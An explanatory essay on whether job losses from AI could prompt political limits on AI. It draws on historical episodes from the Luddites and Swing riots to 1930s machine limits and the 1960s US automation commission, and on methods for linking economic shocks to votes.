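# Job losses from AI as a trigger for political limits on AI

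## How job losses could lead to limits on AI

If artificial intelligence (AI) displaces many workers, voters and organised occupations may press governments to restrict it, and those restrictions may slow the spread of AI or the development of more capable systems. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of openings for new workers, because a machine or a foreign producer now does the work. Economists and political scientists have studied earlier displacements closely, mostly for their effects on wages, votes and the demand for welfare. They have paid less attention to whether job losses also lead to limits on the technology that caused them.

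### From a lost job to a slower technology

Job losses from AI lead to limits on it only if six things happen in order. First, workers lose jobs to AI. Second, people attribute the losses to AI, which they may fail to do even when AI is the cause. Third, they demand action. Fourth, a party, a union or a professional body takes up the demand. Fifth, the demand becomes a binding measure through legislation, regulation or a contract. Sixth, the measure slows AI in practice.

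Job losses from AI may not lead to limits on AI, because the process can stop at several stages. Suppose a country's insurers give the work of 50,000 claims handlers to AI. If they stop recruiting instead of dismissing anyone, the loss falls on school-leavers who never learn that they would have been hired. If the insurers do dismiss people, the handlers may blame a call centre abroad. If they blame AI, they may ask only for a year's pay. If they want a ban, their union may be too small to win one from a governing party that is counting on AI for growth. A friendlier party may win the next election, but a committee may turn its bill into a retraining fund. If parliament does pass a law, it may only require a human to sign every rejected claim. The insurers would then keep 2,000 handlers to sign, and the law would barely affect the companies that build AI.

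Job losses may not lead to limits on AI if people blame something else for them. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) points to research in which people blame trade and immigration for harm that technology did. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* therefore expects a real backlash only when heavy job losses coincide with a clear public story that AI is to blame.

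People who see that a technology threatens their jobs may still not want to slow it. Most of the survey studies that Haslberger and colleagues review find that workers at greater risk from technology lean towards redistribution and unemployment benefits. Experiments have produced different and less consistent results. Gallego and colleagues found that informing people about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for benefits. In a series of similar experiments, Zhang changed what people believed about automation without changing which policies they wanted. Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 British adults a set of office tasks in July 2023 and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group felt no more at risk than the others and was less inclined to support government limits on AI, yet it moved to the left on social policy. Using a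 chatbot for half an hour is very different from losing a job, so the result is weak evidence of how people will react after losing their own.

Salience, meaning how much an issue affects people's votes, also matters, because someone can tell a pollster that AI needs limits and then vote based on food prices.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Even in 2026, such speeches made up less than 1% of the total. Earlier research had linked exposure to automation with support for the radical right, but radical-right parties describe AI as an opportunity, much as the mainstream right does, which is evidence against a quick backlash. Only the radical left mainly calls for restriction, and parties in government favor adoption more than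 parties in opposition. Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that all this could change once displacement becomes visible. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects job disruption to become a mainstream political issue more easily than other AI risks, whose stakes are either too abstract or without precedent, and thinks strategists in both main American parties may see it as a way to win votes.

### Compensation, training and limits

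A government can respond to job losses from AI in four broad ways, apart from doing nothing or speeding AI up. Compensation is help for people who lose work, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income. Training prepares people for other work. A deployment limit is a rule or contract that restricts the use of AI in a workplace, sector or place. A development limit restricts the building of more capable AI, for example through caps on computing power or the moratorium on new AI data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026.

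Only deployment limits and development limits can delay AI. Compensation and training don't restrict the technology, and they may even make its adoption easier, since a worker with a decent pension or a new trade has less reason to oppose it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic study of rapid AI adoption, similarly separates policies that address the consequences of displacement from those that address its cause. For the cause, it lists safety testing before release, phased introduction in sectors such as finance and legal services, and licences for large training runs, the computations that produce a new model. According to the study, training runs are a convenient target for regulation because few companies can afford them and regulators can measure the computing power involved.

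A rule that limits the deployment of AI, such as one that keeps it out of claims offices, does not restrict the development of new models. It also does not restrict AI companies' own use of AI, which may be the use that matters most for further progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI developer Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for some 80% of the speed-up.

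Deployment limits could still affect research indirectly by reducing its funding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might move past human level, says returns from deployment could help sustain the enormous investment behind further progress. Although a rule for one occupation would barely affect those returns, a ban on AI across most office work in a large market would presumably reduce them noticeably.

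Limits on AI development restrict research directly. Genewein and colleagues think a deliberate slowdown is plausible, either through foresight or in response to accidents and societal backlash. But they also expect economic and military rivalry to push against it, and they warn that development may move to countries with weaker oversight. A national limit may therefore slow AI more in that country than worldwide.

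So far, politicians have talked more about investing in AI and speeding its adoption than about restricting it. Of the responses to AI and work that Chueri and Törnberg counted, 55.2% concerned investment and faster adoption, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. The low figure for compensation contrasts with most earlier research, which expects technological disruption to produce demands for it, though Chueri and Törnberg had predicted that regulation and investment would come up more often. The figure for regulation and restriction overstates support for limiting AI to protect jobs. The largest topic within that category was copyright and the protection of creative work, while safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of it, or about 6% of all responses. The counts also come from speeches, most of which never lead to laws.

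### Why forecasters of AI progress care

Forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate technical and economic trends. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projects the growth of computing power, research labour and data, and adds the speed-up from using AI in AI research. It lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as factors that might slow the trend, but does not include a political reaction to AI's own effects.

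In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention and had not thought much about it. They decided that their forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. This forecast similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

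That is a reasonable way to forecast, but a reader who ignores the condition may expect milestones too early. Suppose a forecast puts a milestone at the start of 2030, and a law at the start of 2028 halves the pace of progress. The two remaining years of work then take four, and the milestone slips to 2032. The forum post *Protectionism will slow the deployment of AI* argues that professionals whose jobs are threatened will win rules that slow deployment. One reader replied that such rules would slow research as well, even if they were badly designed.

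A political backlash against job losses can delay only the AI milestones that come after it. If a milestone is forecast for 2027 and arrives that year, a law passed in 2028 comes too late to affect the forecast. How much job losses should change a forecast therefore depends on whether AI displaces large numbers of workers before it reaches the capabilities in question, and on how long the political response then takes.

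### How researchers tie a shock to votes

A ballot does not record whether the voter lost a job to an import or a robot. Researchers therefore compare places. They begin with exposure, a measure of how far a place, occupation or person stands to be affected by a shock, whether or not anyone there has lost a job yet. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, explain the usual method, which combines the earlier mix of industries in each place with what later happened to each industry nationally. In symbols, the exposure of place *i* is

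*Xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Dⱼ*

where *wᵢⱼ* is the share of the place's workers in industry *j* before the shock, and *Dⱼ* is the size of the national shock to that industry.

Suppose 20% of a town's workers make furniture and 5% make toys. Over the next ten years, imports from China grow by an amount equal to 10% of national demand for furniture and 30% for toys. The town's exposure to these imports is 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.5. A hospital town with 2% of its workers in furniture and none in toys has an exposure of 0.2. If a party's vote then rises faster in towns like the first, imports may be the reason.

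Rising imports may not be what changed votes. American imports could have grown because American factories were already failing, and those failures could have changed votes on their own. Researchers therefore look for an outside source of variation in imports, which economists call an instrument. The best-known studies of Chinese imports use the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. If those countries also import many more Chinese toys, the cause is probably in China rather than in the politics or economy of one American town.

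The instrument still needs to be justified, and Borusyak and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One is to argue that the shocks fell on industries more or less at random. This requires many industries, because shocks to only a few could line up with voting trends by chance. The other is to argue that places with more and less of an industry would have changed in the same way without the shock. That argument fails if another shock hit the same places through the same industries. This is a real risk, because, as *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) notes, well-known studies of Chinese imports and of industrial robots start from similar figures for past local employment.

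Political scientists have not always been careful about this. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park 2026), left unfinished at the author's death, found that only about half of the articles published since 2021 cite either defence. When Park reran one study of Chinese imports and European elections with corrected procedures, its result was no longer statistically significant.

The method has two further weaknesses that matter for AI in particular. It measures differences between places, so it can miss a fear that rises equally everywhere, as fear of AI in office work might. It also measures only votes, and a shift in votes is not evidence that any policy followed, let alone one that slowed the technology.

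### What the unemployment rate misses

The obvious measure of job loss is the unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in the United States in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that has no job. It comes from a monthly survey, not from a count of people who draw unemployment benefits. It leaves out people without work who have not looked for a job in the past four weeks, unless they are waiting to return from a temporary layoff.

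According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 6.2 million Americans wanted a job in December 2025 but did not count as unemployed, 684,000 more than a year earlier. They include "discouraged" workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there is no job for them.

Young people who have never been hired count as unemployed if they keep applying for jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) put the number of these unemployed "new entrants" at 765,000 in November of that year. But a graduate who stays on for another degree because nobody is hiring does not count as unemployed, and one who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

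In a town with a labour force of 10,000, of whom 400 are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 4%. If AI displaces 300 workers and all of them look for work, the rate rises to 7%. If 100 of them stop looking, it rises only to about 6.1%. If employers also close 200 openings to school-leavers, who then stay in education, the rate remains at about 6.1%, although the town now has 500 fewer jobs. AI may cause this last kind of loss first, since stopping hiring is cheaper than dismissing workers and attracts less attention.

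For this reason, the size of the loss should include closed openings wherever anyone counted them. Size is the first of four facts needed to compare episodes. The second is attribution, or what people blamed at the time. The third is the measure enacted, if any, and whether it was compensation, training, a deployment limit or a development limit. The fourth is the lag, the time from the start of the job losses to a given political result. One episode can have several lags, because votes may shift at the next election and a law may take another ten years.

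## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

English workers twice attacked machines on a large scale in the early nineteenth century. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines in the Midlands and the north. In 1830 farm labourers across the south and east began to destroy threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots, named after the signature on many of the threatening letters sent to farmers. Hardly any of these workers could vote. Parliament did not restrict the machines after either wave of attacks, but the Swing riots may have slowed the spread of threshing machines.

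### The Luddites

Machines threatened some Luddites far more than others. The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated knitting machines that had existed for more than 200 years. The knitters wanted better pay and an end to cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth and to the hiring of people who had served no apprenticeship. They didn't want to abolish the frames. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that did the same work with far fewer people. In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers attacked power looms.

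The weavers' fears proved justified. The incomes of hand-loom weavers later fell to bare subsistence as the power loom spread (Frey, Berger and Chen, *Political machinery*, 2018). In Northamptonshire, where the local cloth trade could not compete with factories, former weavers crowded for decades into farm work, which paid much less than weaving once had.

Workers also tried lawful means. The croppers had asked Parliament to enforce an old law against gig mills, machines that raised the surface of the cloth before shearing, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809. In 1812 the knitters promoted a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it.

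Parliament acted quickly against the rioters. In March 1812, about a year after the first attacks, it passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime to break a stocking or lace frame. Many knitters worked at home on frames they did not own, and the act required them to tell the owner within 24 hours if anyone damaged the frame, and to go before a magistrate within 48.

Some members of the Commons opposed the bill. *Frame Work Bill*, in Hansard, the official record of debates, records one member voting against it despite the "alarming situation" in Nottinghamshire. Three days later, according to Hansard, another objected that the law's only certainty was that it might lead to deaths without preventing any offences. In 1788, Parliament had overwhelmingly rejected the death penalty for machine breaking, according to Wikipedia's *Protection of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1788*.

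The 1812 act was temporary. A second *Frame Breaking Act*, passed in the 1813 session, replaced the death penalty with transportation to a penal colony for life or for at least seven years. One member thought even this unnecessary because the disturbances had ceased, according to Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*. After new attacks in 1816, Parliament restored the death penalty in 1817 with an act on the *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*.

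The government also sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808. Frey and colleagues conclude that the Luddites achieved nothing beyond provoking the government's response. That seems right about the machines, since machine finishing spread through Yorkshire in the following years and ended the croppers' trade. But it understates what the knitters gained, because they had mostly asked for better pay and some Nottingham employers did raise their rates for a time.

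### The Captain Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail, which gave them work in winter, when farms had little else for them to do. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) estimates that threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought them in larger numbers only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Women and boys could run the machines, so they created no skilled jobs for the men they displaced.

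The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. They usually demanded higher wages as well as the removal of the machines.

Some magistrates, most famously in Norfolk, advised farmers to raise wages and stop using threshing machines. In December 1830 the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them and reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them.

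### Did the machines cause the riots?

Labourers had other reasons to riot in 1830. The harvest was poor, and revolutions had just broken out in France and Belgium. Landowners had been enclosing common land, where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Returning soldiers and Irish migrants competed for work, and poor relief was under strain.

To find out how much threshing machines mattered to the riots, Caprettini and Voth compared the locations of both across 9,674 parishes. They located the machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". The search found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in agricultural surveys of the time. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine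 and in 13.6% of the others.

Parishes with machines may have differed from those without in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth adjusted for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women, and the distance from the first riot, among other things. After these adjustments, each known machine was still associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

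Even after these adjustments, a simple comparison would understate the effect of the machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Soil type therefore affected where farmers bought machines but was not itself affected by the risk of a riot. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many known machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and averaged fewer than 0.2 riots, compared with more than 0.4. Before 1830, soil type had no clear connection with unrest.

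This method attributes about 6.5 riots to each known machine, which sounds implausible. The figure is probably so high because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertised machine. If there were about nine machines for every known one, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

The instrument would mislead if something else, such as the bad harvest, had hit wheat-growing parishes especially hard in 1830. The calm of earlier decades can't rule that out. Caprettini and Voth also lacked the data to adjust for anger about poor relief or Irish immigration. But the rioters' choice of targets also points to the machines. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that threshing machines were an important cause, though not the only one.

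The machines led to much less unrest where labourers could more easily find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as tentative, because the soil method doesn't work well in these smaller samples.

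The effect on unemployment looks modest by comparison. In 1834, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in parishes where the machines had spread than elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different. That figure comes from a few hundred parishes, after rioters had destroyed many machines. It would also not count a labourer who still had some work in January but earned half as much as before.

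### Did the riots slow the machines?

In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the farm labourers to have been the most effective machine breakers of the nineteenth century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing riots. This is remarkable because the labourers had no union, vote or legal support.

The length of the delay is much less certain, because Caprettini and Voth's record of machines ends in July 1830. Steam-powered threshing became common around the middle of the century, which suggests a delay of perhaps one or two decades in the districts where farmers gave up their machines. Some farmers might have given them up even without the riots. Labour was cheap, and a farmer who dismissed workers for the winter helped pay for their poor relief through local taxes, so a machine saved him less money than it seemed to.

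Fear of unrest and the cost of idle labourers probably both discouraged farmers from using labour-saving methods. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer, described in an 1852 book, who had so many labourers to keep occupied that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using a plough. They take this as a sign that farmers avoided labour-saving methods where they feared protest.

### Frey's argument about power

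The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that governments long blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest more than they valued growth, and that industrialisation took off in Britain once this changed. In *Automation and its enemies*, Frey and Rahbari note that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for fear of social unrest. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, writes that in the past the market alone almost never decided whether a new technique was adopted. An institution outside the market usually had to approve it, which gave people who stood to lose from it a chance to block it.

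According to Frey and Rahbari, British governments were the first to side with inventors instead of rioting workers. These governments had come to see mechanisation as critical to Britain's position in foreign trade, and the workers who opposed it had too little power to change the governments' minds. Frey does not think these workers were irrational. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%, while working hours rose by 20%, so hourly pay probably fell. On this view, the state forced industrialisation on workers who had not accepted it.

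The Luddite episode fits the argument well but is not a strong test of it. Within a few years, Parliament repealed an old limit on machines, turned down a new set of trade rules and made frame breaking a capital crime. But Britain was at war in 1812, and a government at war might have crushed any armed rising, whatever it thought about machines. The penalties also became milder when the attacks stopped and harsher when they resumed, as one would expect of a government that mainly wanted order.

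The Swing riots fit Frey's account less well. Melbourne behaved as Frey would predict, but the magistrates who told farmers to stop using their machines did not. They lived among the rioters, and many were landowners whose own barns could burn. National and local authorities took different views of unrest and growth, and if Hobsbawm and Rudé are right, the local response had more effect on the machines than the national one.

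Historians also disagree about how badly workers fared. Gregory Clark, whose figures Frey and colleagues discuss, is more optimistic about wages from the 1820s onwards, but later work by Robert Allen largely supports the more pessimistic view. In the 1930s, American and German authorities again restricted some machines. Frey's argument therefore better explains why Britain's central government sided with the factory owners than when governments in general stop blocking technology.

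### If the displaced can vote

Frey argues that the main difference between the Industrial Revolution and the present is that the Luddites had no political rights. In *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (2019), he writes that people who lose out to machines no longer need sticks and stones, because they can "simply show up on Election Day". He and his colleagues had already looked for an effect of automation on voting in the 2016 American election.

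The vote lets people protest without risking transportation or worse, as a labourer did when he broke a threshing machine. Far more people will therefore act on a grievance, including those who would never join a riot. A government that has to face them at the next election also has more reason to make concessions than Melbourne had.

Voting is a less direct way to stop a machine than breaking it. The Swing rioters could disable a threshing machine in one night, and every farmer nearby knew what they wanted. A voter who has lost work to a machine has to choose between candidates who differ on many other things, and may be outnumbered by people who like the cheaper goods.

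In the early 1830s, fear of displaced workers helped bring about electoral reform rather than limits on machines. In the general election of 1831, the small minority who could vote favoured supporters of parliamentary reform more strongly where there had been riots nearby. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more of the middle class but did nothing about threshing machines. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

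## Mass unemployment and machinery in the 1930s and 1960s

In the Depression of the 1930s, many people blamed machines for mass unemployment. By then most American and German workers could vote, unlike the Luddites. The American government let industries limit the use of some machines, mostly to hold down output and keep up prices. The German government banned cigar machines, mainly to save jobs. Americans blamed machines again between about 1958 and 1966, when unemployment was much lower than in the 1930s. In the 1960s the American government paid for retraining and appointed a commission, but it didn't limit any machines.

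### Machines and the Depression

American unemployment rose from about 3% of the labour force in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, and was still near 15% in 1940. In Germany, about 30% of workers had no job in 1932, and labour offices counted about six million unemployed at the start of 1933. The two countries' rates are only roughly comparable, partly because the American estimates count people on government relief projects as unemployed.

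The main cause of mass unemployment in the 1930s was a collapse in spending, but people were worried about machines before the crash. The New Republic (1927) warned that machines often threw people out of work for long enough to cause great hardship, and pointed out that factory employment had been falling while productivity was high and rising. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", which he thought was temporary but feared would grow faster than the number of new jobs (The Wilson Quarterly, *Automation Anxiety*). In the same year Paul Douglas, an economist who later became a senator, argued that better machinery raises national income and does not put people out of work permanently. ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, quotes his argument with approval. Some of the disagreement was about words, because economists have never agreed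 on what "technological unemployment" means (Küsters and Schneider, 2025, *What is Technological Unemployment?*).

A slump can also make machines appear to be causing job losses that are really due to a lack of orders. Employers dismiss their least productive workers first, and the rest work harder for fear of losing their jobs, so output per hour can rise while employment falls. An observer in 1933 might have mistaken this for the effect of machinery.

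According to the American Historical Association, worries about technological unemployment, which President Franklin Roosevelt shared, led to calls for a "science holiday", a pause in research. Catholic associations in New Jersey asked for a law to regulate working hours, wages, profits and the use of machinery, in a resolution included in the Congressional Record (1933).

Unions put more effort into shortening the working week than into stopping machines. Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (2000) titles its chapter on labour "No power on earth can stop improved machinery", which suggests they had little hope of doing so. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week, which would have shared the remaining work among more people without restricting any machine, but the House did not pass it. When the bill came back two years later, opponents objected that it conflicted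 with the laws of nature and of economics and exceeded the powers of Congress (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Thirty-Hour Work Week*, 1935).

### Machine limits in the American industry codes

Roosevelt's government preferred a broader plan to the thirty-hour bill. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 allowed trade associations to draft "codes of fair competition", which became binding once the president approved them. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, supervised the codes. Sage American History's *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933* reproduces the act's aims, which included relieving unemployment and avoiding undue restriction of production, "except as may be temporarily required". Several industries relied heavily on that exception.

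The first National Recovery Administration (NRA) code, for cotton mills, limited workers to 40 hours a week and most productive machinery to two 40-hour shifts, or 80 hours. The NRA's *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934) later extended the machine limit to machines on which mills finished their own wide sheeting. The NRA also defined the machinery used for mercerised yarn, which is cotton treated to make it stronger and shinier, so that the 80-hour limit would cover it. Further orders in the NRA's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934) temporarily limited machine hours for wide bed sheeting and cut them again for fine goods. Another order, listed in a later volume, reduced the hours of printing machines in February 1934.

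A limit on machine hours does little to save jobs. Suppose a mill needs 20 weavers on each shift to run its looms. If a code cuts it from three shifts to two, it employs 40 weavers instead of 60. Another mill with idle looms may pick up the lost orders and hire 20 people, but no weaver has replaced a loom. The limit does stop the busiest mills from oversupplying the market, which supports prices and helps mills that could not fill a third shift anyway.

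The amendment on sheeting fits this reading. An industry committee recommended it, and it classed running finishing machines for more than two shifts as an unfair competitive practice. The workers didn't see such limits as protection either. When the mills got permission to cut machine hours by a quarter in the summer of 1934, the textile union threatened to strike because shorter running time meant less pay. A general textile strike followed in September over this and other grievances.

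Other codes limited new machinery. The index to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935) lists such limits for air transport, alloy castings, glassware, and asphalt shingles and roofing. Their purpose is harder to judge. New machines often need fewer workers, so a limit on them could protect jobs, but it also keeps out new competitors and preserves the value of old equipment. Protecting jobs is an unlikely motive in air transport, where more equipment would usually have meant more flights and more staff.

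The rest of the codes also suggest a concern with prices. According to a Brookings Institution report reproduced in the hearings, 79% of the codes regulated practices in ways that tended to set a minimum price. A code for pencil makers assigned each producer a maximum share of sales and gave no share to new capacity. Witnesses repeatedly complained that the codes fostered monopoly, though others denied it.

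Coal mining provides the best American evidence that fear of displacement led to a limit on machines. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Finance, a witness described a bargain to preserve employment, in which mine operators gave up mechanisation and miners accepted $4.50 a day instead of $5. The miners' acceptance of lower wages suggests that they took the threat seriously, but this brief account does not establish how far the operators kept to the bargain. The miners' union later accepted machines in return for better pay and benefits.

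All these limits were short-lived. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the code system, which would have expired in June unless Congress renewed it. Congress was already arguing about what to do with the system because the codes had become unwieldy, according to *National Industrial Recovery Act 1933-1935*. The ruling concerned the powers of Congress and the president, not machines. Over the next three years Congress passed new laws restoring the act's union protections, minimum wages and maximum working hours. It did not restore the general system of machine limits, which suggests that voters did not care much about them.

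### Germany's ban on cigar machines

Germans still made most cigars by hand in 1933, and the trade was important in some poor rural districts. The museum text *Machine Shop* describes one such area in Baden, between Offenburg and Emmendingen, where 263 plants employed about 13,000 people in 1929. That was a tenth of the German cigar industry's workers, which implies a national total of about 130,000. Other European countries had begun to mechanise, and Sweden and the Netherlands were exporting machines that could replace hand rollers.

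In July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took power, the German government restricted the use of cigar-making machines by law. According to *Machine Shop*, the priority was to save jobs, especially because the policy made good propaganda. The exception was cheroots, a simpler kind of cigar, which some factories continued to make by machine.

This deployment limit was meant to prevent displacement and came before most of it had happened. The Depression had put people out of work for reasons other than machinery, and the government then protected jobs that a machine might take next. Displacing every cigar worker in the country would have added only about 2% to the six million unemployed. A ban in a small, labour-intensive trade was an easy way for the government to show that it was doing something.

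The ban also protected existing firms, most of them small, from competitors who could afford machines, which may help explain why it lasted so long. Germany was short of workers by the late 1930s, so the original reason for the ban no longer applied, but the law stayed in force until the 1950s and held back one technology in one industry for about twenty years.

The cigar law is weak evidence that voters or unions can force a government to restrict machines. The Nazi regime had dissolved the free trade unions in May 1933 and banned the last rival parties in July, so it faced no competitive election and needed no parliamentary majority. The law is better evidence that a government may choose to restrict machines when unemployment is extremely high and the affected industry is too small for the cost to matter much.

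### The automation scare

Americans largely stopped debating technological unemployment after 1940. A discussion on the economics website Econlib about Bix's book attributes this to World War II, which made productivity a priority, and later to the growth of a suburban middle class and economists' new interest in total demand.

Concern about machines and unemployment returned in the late 1950s. Unemployment had averaged about 3% in 1953, when the Korean War ended. It averaged 6.8% in the recession year of 1958 and 6.7% in 1961, and it stayed above its 1953 level even in the better years between recessions. Meanwhile, computers were appearing in factories and offices. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public, as machines seemed able to run assembly lines, do secretarial work and perhaps replace managers.

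Some groups did lose many jobs. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, reported 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War, even after two years of recovery. Coal mining employment had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954. Cotton pickers and other farm machines had driven many Black workers off the land and into cities, where they competed for a shrinking number of factory jobs. Officials in much of the South had kept most of these workers from voting.

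In May 1961, in the same speech that proposed a moon landing, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. The programme would focus on places with chronic unemployment and teach new skills to replace those that automation had made obsolete, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). At a press conference in February 1962, Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men.

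Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act the following month, about four years after the recession of 1958. The act paid for courses and gave many trainees an allowance roughly equal to unemployment benefits. It placed no restriction on employers who automated. As jobs for experienced workers became easier to find, officials shifted the programme towards young people and the poor.

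President Lyndon Johnson was more optimistic in public. When he signed the law creating the automation commission in August 1964, he said that automation was not an enemy and could be an ally of prosperity if the country planned ahead. Earlier that year, White House economists had warned against yielding to the fear "that the machine will become our master", as quoted by ITIF.

### What the commission found

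The commission had fourteen members, including three union leaders, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow and several company heads. One company head, Thomas Watson of IBM, took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM sold them. The commission's report appeared in February 1966.

The commission's central argument was that the number of people out of work depended on total spending, while machines affected which workers lost their jobs. It accepted that technology was advancing faster than before. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. But it found no sharp break, and it rejected the view that the country would soon produce so much with so few workers that paid employment would become obsolete.

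Its reasoning can be put as a simple sum. The unemployment rate stays roughly constant if

*g = p + n − h*

where *g* is the growth of output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the yearly fall in average working hours. Suppose output per hour rises by 3%, the labour force by 1.5%, and hours fall by 0.5%. Output then has to grow by 4% to keep unemployment steady. If it grows by only 3%, unemployment rises by about one percentage point a year.

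According to the commission, this is roughly what went wrong in the 1950s. Output had grown by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953, but by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, while the labour force was growing faster than before. Another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. After 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, even though companies kept automating.

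That fall in unemployment is strong evidence that machines had not caused the general rise. Tax cuts and other spending policies could not have reversed the rise so quickly if employers no longer needed the workers. This argument assumes that extra spending creates work for people and not mainly for more machines. The assumption was correct for the machines of 1966, but it would be wrong if AI could do nearly all new work as cheaply as a person.

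The commission also thought there was time to adjust. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and another five to have a large effect on the economy. Most of the technologies that would matter by 1976 were therefore already visible.

Besides retraining, the commission recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, guarantee a minimum family income, provide 14 years of free education, and help families move out of declining areas. It also proposed a national computer system to match workers with jobs. Nearly all of these proposals were for compensation, training or help in finding work.

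### Why Congress did not limit automation

Congress had settled much of the question in advance by asking the commission, in the law that created it, to recommend ways to "support and promote technological change", share the costs and help displaced workers. In an introduction the commission requested, its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that there should be no thought of deliberately slowing technology.

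More surprisingly, the union leaders on the commission did not ask for limits either. Walter Reuther of the car workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes, formerly of the machinists, complained that the report lacked urgency. They asked for voluntary national economic planning, which would not have forced any company to delay installing a machine. Unions could also negotiate with employers over machines, as the dockworkers did in the 1960s. Most of their members still had jobs, and many were earning more as productivity rose, so a general limit on automation would have put those gains at risk.

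Some supporters of compensation wanted it partly because it would advance automation. Philip Sporn, another member of the commission, called for vigorous programmes to help people displaced by new technology, and argued that these would reduce resistance to change and so promote further progress. Patrick Haggerty, the president of Texas Instruments, joined this statement.

The government in the 1960s could also cut taxes. If weak spending was the main cause of unemployment, tax cuts could create jobs while companies continued to automate. Roosevelt's government had been much less confident of this in 1933, which may be one reason it let industries restrict production.

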